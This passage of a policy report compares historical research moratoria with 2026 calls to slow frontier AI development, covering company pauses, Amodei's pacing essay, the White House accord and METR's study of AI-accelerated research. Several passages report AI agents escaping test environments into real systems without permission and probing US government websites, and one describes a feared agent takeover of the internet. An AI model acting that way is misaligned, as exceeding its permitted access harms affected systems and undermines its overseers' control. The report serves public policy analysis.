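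Researchers used modified bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. Nobody has reported an outbreak caused by the experiments that worried Berg's group. From 1978 the NIH relaxed its guidelines, because further research suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. The halt may therefore have prevented no harm, but researchers gave up little to find that out.

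The system of review has lasted longer than the fears that led to it. According to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, any institution with NIH funding for this kind of work must still have a biosafety committee to review it. In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing the guidelines after nearly 50 years. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a policy that would cover all biological hazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research.

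### Nuclear tests

Fallout, the radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion, became a public issue in 1954. The bomb in an American test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 8 its designers had expected, and fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, write that radiation certainly played a role in one crew member's death. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised questions about contaminated food. A government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

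The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing, which put the US under pressure to do the same. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect almost any test in the atmosphere and 90% of underground tests of five kilotons or more. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries hurried through a last round of tests in September and October. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates the moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961, nearly three times as long as Eisenhower had offered.

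The three governments meant to use the time to negotiate a permanent ban, but they could not agree on inspections. An underground test looks much like a small earthquake on a seismograph, so the US wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. At first it asked for about 20 visits a year, and later it was willing to consider as few as five. The Soviet Union never offered more than three. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

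A technical mistake made things worse. Soon after the Geneva meeting, the US announced new data suggesting that underground tests were harder to detect than the experts had thought. Soviet negotiators rightly challenged the numbers. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

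The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the US followed within weeks. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, count a record 178 tests worldwide in 1962. In the six years before the moratorium, the three powers had averaged about 39 atmospheric tests a year. That average leaves out underground tests, so the two counts are not quite comparable, but the jump is large. Weapons laboratories had kept designing during the moratorium and had many new designs to test when it ended, as AI companies might after a pause.

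Interest in a nuclear test ban revived after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed on the rest in ten days. The resulting treaty prohibits tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries can detect them without on-site inspections. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The US, the Soviet Union and Britain have not tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere since they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. France and China refused to sign, and Burr and Montford count about 50 later atmospheric tests by France and 23 by China, the last in 1980. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did almost nothing to slow the arms race. President Kennedy had won the support of American military leaders by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, and underground testing went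 on for three decades. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty made a full ban less likely for a time, because it removed the part of the arms race that the public could see and most disliked.

### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere, break up and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed any such loss.

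The first measures against CFCs dealt with spray cans, because manufacturers could easily replace the gas in them. The household products company S.C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in 1975, many shoppers switched to pumps and roll-ons, and in 1978 the US banned CFCs in most aerosols. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, but no government stopped all CFC production. World production fell for several years, then rose again in the 1980s as other uses grew.

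DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 that it would stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. The promise, which resembles a modern AI company's safety policy, left DuPont to judge the evidence itself. When three US senators asked the company in early 1988 to keep its word, its chairman replied that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than a month later, after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over populated parts of the world, DuPont announced that it would phase out production. Governments had agreed six months earlier on a treaty that limited its competitors as well.

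That treaty was the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which followed a 1985 framework convention. Two months after the convention, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". The protocol originally required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members could not trade in CFCs with non-members, and developing countries got ten extra years to comply. A panel of scientists had to review the evidence at least every four years, and members could then vote to tighten the limits on listed chemicals without waiting for every parliament to ratify a new treaty.

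The members used these powers quickly. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund, paid for by richer countries, to help poorer ones switch. China and India joined within two years. In 1992 the members moved the deadline for rich countries from 2000 to 1996, and in 2016 they agreed to reduce the gases that had replaced CFCs, because those gases warm the climate.

Countries have now phased out about 99% of the substances the protocol controls. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The benefit is unusually easy to estimate because the chemistry is well understood. Newman and colleagues calculated in 2009 that two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 without controls.

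Scientists detected a violation of the CFC ban from a distance. In 2018 an American-led team reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The violation had gone on for roughly six years before it was reported, a delay that was tolerable only because ozone loss is slow.

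### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research changes an organism to give it a new or stronger trait. The disputed experiments make dangerous viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board urged journals to leave out key details in case terrorists used them, though it later reversed its advice.

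In January 2012, researchers agreed to stop experiments on modified H5N1 viruses for 60 days to allow time for discussion, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The pause lasted a year, until 40 of the scientists who had joined it declared it over, arguing that some countries had met its aims and others soon would. The US had not yet finished its rules. In CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), the molecular biologist Richard Ebright calls the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* also regretted the lack of an independent assessment, but credited the pause with closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits.

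The US government imposed a second halt in October 2014, after what Selgelid describes as mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). The halt would end when the government adopted a new policy, which was supposed to take nine months but took three years and two months. The director of the NIH said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* that the agency had funded some gain-of-function experiments throughout the halt.

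NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) says that a health department panel would review any proposal likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced virus that could cause a pandemic, before the NIH decided whether to fund it. GAO reports that the NIH had referred only four projects by July 2025. The researchers changed three of them, and the fourth received no funding. The low number over seven years might mean that such experiments are rare, or that officials interpreted the definition narrowly. In 2023, GAO asked the department to standardise the terms it used to identify these projects, but the department had not done so by December 2025.

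A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, and to end funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The officials missed the deadline. A former NIH adviser told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came out on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

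*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as helping an agent spread or reviving an extinct one. A new independent body will review doubtful cases. Researchers who fail to report a banned result can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded work or, in most cases, purely computational work. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have written their guidance and set up the reviews.

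The US ban on "dangerous" gain-of-function research seems to satisfy neither its opponents nor advocates of stricter oversight. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. It also quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could prove too lax or too strict.

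The effect of 14 years of pauses and reviews is hard to judge. GAO found no outbreak in the literature it examined that had definitely come from this research, though one of the eight experts it interviewed was convinced that COVID-19 had. The experts split evenly over whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments.

### Why some halts led to lasting rules

The four cases differ in several ways that could explain their outcomes.

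| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear tests | Ozone | Virus experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped first | Two kinds of experiment | All tests by three powers | CFCs in most spray cans, in a few countries | Making H5N1 more transmissible |
| Planned length | Until hazards were better understood | 1 year | Permanent | 60 days, then 9 months |
| Actual length | 7 months | 2 years 10 months | Permanent | 1 year, then 3 years 2 months |
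| What followed | NIH guidelines, 1976 to today | A burst of tests, then the 1963 treaty | Montreal Protocol, 1987 to today | Project reviews from 2017, new policy in 2026 |
| Who had to comply | A small research field | Three governments | A few large producers | A small research field |
| Spotting violations from outside | Hard | Easy in the air, hard underground | Easy but slow | Hard |
| Substitute | Safer bacteria | Underground tests | Other gases | Disputed |
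| Plan for a successor | Yes | Negotiations only | Built up in stages | None in 2012, a process in 2014 |
| Profits given up | Very low | Very low | Moderate | Very low |

Having few participants probably helps, but it cannot explain the differences between the four cases, because it was true of all of them. Low commercial stakes are not enough to make rules last either. The US repeatedly rewrote its rules for virus research, where little commercial money was at stake, while the ozone rules lasted even though CFC producers had much more to lose.

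Detection matters a great deal when the parties distrust each other. The best evidence is that the same governments, with the same weapons, failed to agree in 1961 on a nuclear test ban that needed inspections, then quickly agreed in 1963 on one that did not. The Cuban missile crisis had changed the politics in between, so detection was not the only difference. Rules can also last when violations are hard to see from outside, as they did for recombinant DNA. Biologists depended on the NIH for money, and they had little reason to cheat when they could do most of the same work with safer bacteria.

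Virus researchers depended on the same funder, but had no agreed substitute for the experiments under review. For two of the four projects sent for review, the panel found no safer way to answer the scientific question. A researcher who can't run such an experiment can't answer the question either, and will naturally fight the rule or argue that the work falls outside it.

But companies have to look for substitutes. DuPont shelved its search for new gases in the early 1980s, when further regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked likely. If AI companies expected a rule that rewarded safer methods, some would probably spend more on finding them.

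The two pauses in virus research show that requiring a result before a pause can end makes that result more likely, but makes the length of the pause much less predictable. The 2012 pause had an end date but no rule to replace it, so the researchers could end it when they chose. The 2014 pause could end only when the government adopted a policy, and it did lead to one, though very late.

### The cases people forget

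These four cases are a poor sample. They are famous because something memorable happened, and nobody has a complete list of the moratoria that scientists and campaigners have asked for. Many such calls probably failed like the 2023 letter on AI, which no leading company followed. With five possible explanations and only four cases, it would be easy to seem to find a pattern even if there were none.

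A different selection of cases looks worse. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Anthrax from a military plant killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Russia's president did not admit the truth until 1992. This history is a reason to doubt that a leak would soon expose a large secret AI project.

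In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to produce a baby from a gene-edited embryo before scientists had settled the questions about safety. Most scientists respected this norm, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

Halts can also last longer than announced. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month shutdown of its oldest reactors. They never reopened, and the country closed its last nuclear plants in 2023. Opponents of nuclear power consider this a success, while people who worry about a permanent AI pause can cite it as a warning.

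Even the successes are hard to judge. If a danger was small all along, a halt looks harmless and wise afterwards because nothing went wrong. Only the ozone case has a well-grounded estimate of what would have happened without intervention.

### How well the comparison fits AI

There are about as few frontier AI developers as there were large CFC producers, which favours an agreement. But holdouts matter more for some dangers than for others. Fallout and ozone loss accumulate, so every nuclear test or tonne of CFCs avoided did some good, even while France and China kept testing. If a single uncontrollable AI system could cause a catastrophe, an agreement that covered most developers might fail completely. A leak of an enhanced virus is a closer parallel, and the rules for enhanced-virus research are the least stable of the cases here.

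A forbidden AI training run is hard to tell from ordinary use of the same chips, so it resembles an underground nuclear test more than an atmospheric one. The Geneva experts had a fairly good technical answer to a similar problem in 1958, but the talks still failed because the Soviet Union feared spying and because secret American data turned out to be wrong. Better monitoring technology would help with AI, but both governments would also have to trust the data and accept what else inspectors might learn.

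The analogy with earlier technologies is weakest on substitutes. Specialised AI systems could replace some uses of frontier models, such as reading medical scans, but nothing safer offers the same general ability. A rule could also leave companies a substitute that defeats its purpose, just as underground testing allowed the nuclear arms race to continue. For example, a law that restricted only public releases would reduce the visible harms while companies went on using more dangerous models in-house. Companies would accept such a law quite readily, and public pressure for a stronger one might fade.

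More written proposals exist for what should follow an AI pause than existed for the 2014 pause in virus research. But agreement was possible at Asilomar because participants already believed in a safety method. Biologists had long experience of handling dangerous germs in sealed rooms, whereas AI developers have no safeguard with a comparable record.

AI's rapid change makes it harder to regulate by treaty. The Montreal Protocol on ozone came 13 years after the first warning, and its members then spent decades improving it. That pace worked because the damage built up slowly and the banned chemicals stayed the same. An AI treaty negotiated as slowly would regulate systems no longer in use. Its members would need at least the power that Montreal's members have to tighten limits without a new round of ratification.

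The most serious objection is that none of the four cases involved halting a general-purpose technology with as much commercial and government interest behind it as advanced AI. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's sales in the late 1980s, and the company could hope to profit from the replacements. Frontier models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and governments want the technology too.

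The recombinant DNA halt came before the technology became the basis of a large industry. Genentech, whose scientists helped make the first bacterial insulin, was founded in 1976, the year after Asilomar. The scientists who voted there had careers and ideas at stake, but almost no products or shareholders. AI companies have both, so the "Asilomar for AI" that some people call for would take place under much harder conditions.

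Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample, since governments considered them vital to national survival and still accepted a limit. But that limit did not stop them from building better weapons. In all four cases, people gave up a narrow activity and kept most of what they valued. Amodei's proposed waiting period fits that pattern better than a halt to all frontier training, because a company could keep selling its newest model during the wait. But the waiting period would still restrict the use of AI to build better AI, which a company in a close race may be least willing to give up.

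## What did the warnings and slowdown calls of 2026 change?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Four days later the leaders of four major AI companies said that development should slow down, and by the end of the month six companies had signed an accord with President Trump. Coxon's warning may have changed less than this timing suggests, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their training before he resigned, and any slowdown since then has been too small for outsiders to measure.

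### What was already under way

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had left test environments and reached real computer systems without permission. OpenAI then stopped some of its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. This first pause lasted two weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, and revealed this about a week before Coxon resigned. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

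More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if that became necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. That definition could cover anything from a short delay to a very long halt, which probably made the letter easier to sign.

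No laboratory paused after the open letter of 2023. Lawfare's explanation is that each doubted the others would follow. In the summer of 2026 two companies paused without any assurance that others would do the same, perhaps because each had just had an incident of its own to investigate. Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter instead. One pseudonymous commentator, widely believed to work at OpenAI, suggested that the pauses might be that letter's first success, but hoped that companies would act before an incident next time.

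Two other details help show what Coxon changed. When Anthropic revealed its pause, it promised to say more "in the coming weeks" about how it would contribute to coordinated pacing, so it was already planning some kind of public statement. On 12 August it had also begun giving internal data to METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, for a study of how fast Anthropic's AI was improving.

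### The resignation

Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In posts on X, he said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. If that number comes from X's counter, it includes people who scrolled past and counts some people twice, but it is still a very large audience for a warning about AI. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

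Coxon denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt". The denial is fairly easy to believe, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and its researchers had good financial reasons to stay quiet.

Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon the next day and promised a bill to pause AI development, but he had announced that plan before the resignation. The reaction of other members of Congress is better evidence that the warning had an effect. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that by 13 September legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to act on AI. They had other motives too, because the midterm elections were 51 days away and data centres were unpopular. No federal law had followed by the end of November, when Amodei was still offering an "early outline" of what one might contain.

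### Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet. He did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason.

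He also explained why he had seen little point in a pause in 2023. Companies would have had no good use for the time, because the models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a significant way. He wrote that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thought companies could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous, and they spent that time on alignment.

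The essay proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models, so they would see models that the company was still using only internally.

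Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei expected the easiest of these agreements to be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected joint testing before release to be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued that countries would give up little strategic advantage if they slowed from an extremely fast pace to a merely fast one.

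Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to that immediately. Amodei wrote that the second step should be limited, because if democracies slowed down by more than American companies' lead over Chinese ones, Chinese projects would pull ahead and threaten national security.

### Who agreed and who objected

Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed about two and a half hours after publication, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called its direction correct after nine hours. Musk's answer was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown. But Huamani (2026) notes in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Musk had long voiced similar fears and had suggested in the summer that competitors test each other's models. Neither Musk nor Hassabis gave up anything by agreeing.

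Altman promised more. He said that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, and that it did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. In an interview on 11 September, he announced that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying a share sale is expensive, so this is stronger evidence of sincerity than a post on X. Amodei's essay probably did not cause the decision, since it came out the day after the interview, but Coxon's warning or the incidents themselves might have.

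David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied that a slowdown would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know the calls were a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop". The challenge was useful because it gave the companies something specific to do.

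Other executives objected to coordination itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that each company had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, partly because it would be liable for harm. That argument is reasonable for ordinary accidents but fails for the largest ones, because no court can make a company pay out more than it owns. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, said that market forces were enough and new laws were unnecessary. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

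### What the White House did

Trump at first dismissed the warnings, calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer. Hours later it stopped training its latest models. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI itself would judge when that condition had been met, as with Anthropic's earlier promise to pause. It expected to have to pause again. Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

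On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Meta and Nvidia joined although their heads had just rejected a coordinated slowdown, which suggests they did not expect the accord to require one. The accord relies on an internal safety team to run controls at each company and on outside auditors to check the company's work. Amodei says it also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

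In early October Trump announced a federal task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force set the accord's first deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to set up their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards, and until the standards are ready they may have little to check except each company's own promises.

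Neither deadline requires anyone to delay a model. The accord may make a law less likely, since legislators who wanted to act on AI can now say the president already has. It could also make a law easier to write later, if the auditors find problems the companies have not reported. Both effects depend on how much the auditors are allowed to publish.

### How fast was Anthropic moving?

METR published its study on 5 November. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and figures on staffing and computing power. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. It takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

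In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which are tasks whose results a program or another model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's comparison that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

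The benchmark part of the estimate uses a score that combines results from many tests. METR compared how quickly this score rose from one Anthropic model to the next before and after October 2025. For unreleased models, one useful date was the day most employees could start using them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Lorica report results from several versions of the calculation.

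| Version | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Different assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

METR said most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone do not establish that the speed doubled. The team also relied on evidence readers cannot see, and its members disagreed. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of about 1.3 or 3. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later speed look more impressive than it was.

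METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas. In informal polls, staff thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They can be right even if the company moves only twice as fast, because experiments that are written quickly still have to wait for chips and may fail.

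### What readers could not check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers accelerate. That is a fair reason, since publishing information that speeds up AI research would work against slowing the field down. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, and METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

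The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public account had been less alarming than its private one. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. In a private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and accepted that the real figure might be higher than 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

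*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The announcement came five days after METR's reports, so the reports may have prompted it, but a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose a risk.

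### Did anything slow down?

METR's estimate does not show that the slowdown calls failed, because it compares the year up to October 2026 with an earlier period, and only the last few weeks of that year came after Amodei's essay. The models that staff were using in October had also been in development before then. If anything, METR confirmed the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down.

The companies' announcements are more direct evidence, though all of it comes from the companies themselves.

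| Company and date of announcement | What it delayed | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training | 2 weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
| Anthropic, about 1 September | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in July |
| OpenAI, 25 September | Training of its latest models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | Agents' behaviour on government websites |
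| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Security and alignment work |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Use of a new frontier model in capability research | 14 days per model | A first step towards a speed limit |

There is some confusion about the first pause, which Condon dates to July. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the first two pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Three of the five delays followed incidents, and the other two, which Anthropic announced in November, were precautionary.

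Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic used the six-week training delay mainly to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. The company said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that it would extend the delay if necessary. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

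Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and by that measure he is right. But in September he had hoped for an extra year or two, and Anthropic would need almost nine such delays to gain one year.

The effect on speed is small as well. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate and loses six whole weeks in a year, its average falls to about 1.7 times the old rate. To get back to the old rate by stopping alone, it would have to stop for almost half of every year. A delay to pretraining slows progress less than a full stop, because researchers can keep improving older models and testing ideas for the next one.

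The 14-day wait slows research only slightly at present. In the earlier example of a waiting period, research that took 150 days with an old model took 100 with a new one, and a 14-day wait would lengthen those 100 days to about 105. If the new model made research ten times as fast, however, the wait would lengthen the work from 15 days to about 28. The rule is best seen as a rehearsal that lets the company find out whether it can separate capability research from safety work before the separation matters much.

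Companies kept releasing new models after the calls. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 appeared around the end of September, little more than two weeks after Amodei's essay. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still getting better quickly at work useful for AI research, and that their progress was becoming harder to measure. Companies trained many of these models before the calls, so development could have slowed since then without customers noticing.

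### Why Anthropic did not stop

A delay of a few weeks does not address the concerns of people who object to the project itself. Haggstrom's standard is that most of the world's population should consent first. By that standard, it makes little difference whether Anthropic's next model comes out in December or January, because the company is still deciding for everyone else how much risk they will run.

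Amodei thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and isn't fixed in advance, so a careful company can lower it for everyone. Anthropic tries to do this through what he calls a "race to the top". When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

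He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field. He still opposes a general halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. But he says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

September offers some evidence for Amodei's theory of a race to the top. Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators within days, and the White House then encouraged other companies to do something similar. But a company can host evaluators without falling behind its rivals. A 14-day wait might put it behind, at least once AI does most of the research, so the theory will face a harder test if rivals have to decide whether to copy the wait.

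None of this resolves Haggstrom's objection. Amodei writes that society must have a say and that slower progress would allow time for public debate, but he does not propose waiting for the public's answer. A person can believe that Anthropic makes AI safer than it would otherwise be and still deny that the company has the right to continue.

### What the resignation probably caused

The July incidents are a serious rival explanation for almost everything that followed. They led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, they were one of Amodei's two stated reasons, and they prompted the employees' letter. They may also have influenced Coxon. If so, the resignation and the slowdown calls had a common cause, and the calls might have come without the resignation.

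| Change | Already under way by 8 September | What the resignation may have added |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses | One each at OpenAI and Anthropic | Probably little |
| Amodei's essay | Anthropic had promised to say more | An earlier date and a larger audience |
| Agreement among company heads | OpenAI had endorsed the employees' letter | Speed, and perhaps Musk's support |
| Action in Congress | Sanders had announced his bill | Urgency among other members |
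| Outside evaluation of Anthropic | METR had started work | Possibly a lasting commitment |
| White House accord | Voluntary testing of models | A political reason to act before the election |

The resignation's clearest effect was probably the attention it drew. Tens of millions of people heard about a dispute that had mostly involved AI companies, and members of Congress demanded action within three or four days. This gave the company leaders good reason to speak quickly. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. That could explain why four rivals agreed in nine hours after years of feuding.

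The case for crediting Coxon with the delays in training is weaker. OpenAI's second pause came 17 days after the resignation but only hours after the company disclosed the new incidents. The cause of Anthropic's six-week delay is less clear. The company had recently said it would put safety before speed when the two conflicted, and it may have planned the delay for technical reasons.

The warning's effect on the accord is the most uncertain, because public alarm, pressure from Congress, the companies' own offers and the incidents on government websites all came in the three weeks before it. Nothing Trump said during that time suggests that the warning had changed his mind about the danger, but he may still have wanted to be seen dealing with the public's fear, even if he thought it exaggerated.

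Documents could settle some of this. If Anthropic had a draft of the essay in August with the same three steps, Coxon affected its timing and reception but not its substance. If the company decided on the six-week delay before 8 September, the resignation did not cause it. The first draft of the accord would show whether officials had started work before the public was alarmed. Congress could demand such records. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that it subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the proposal.

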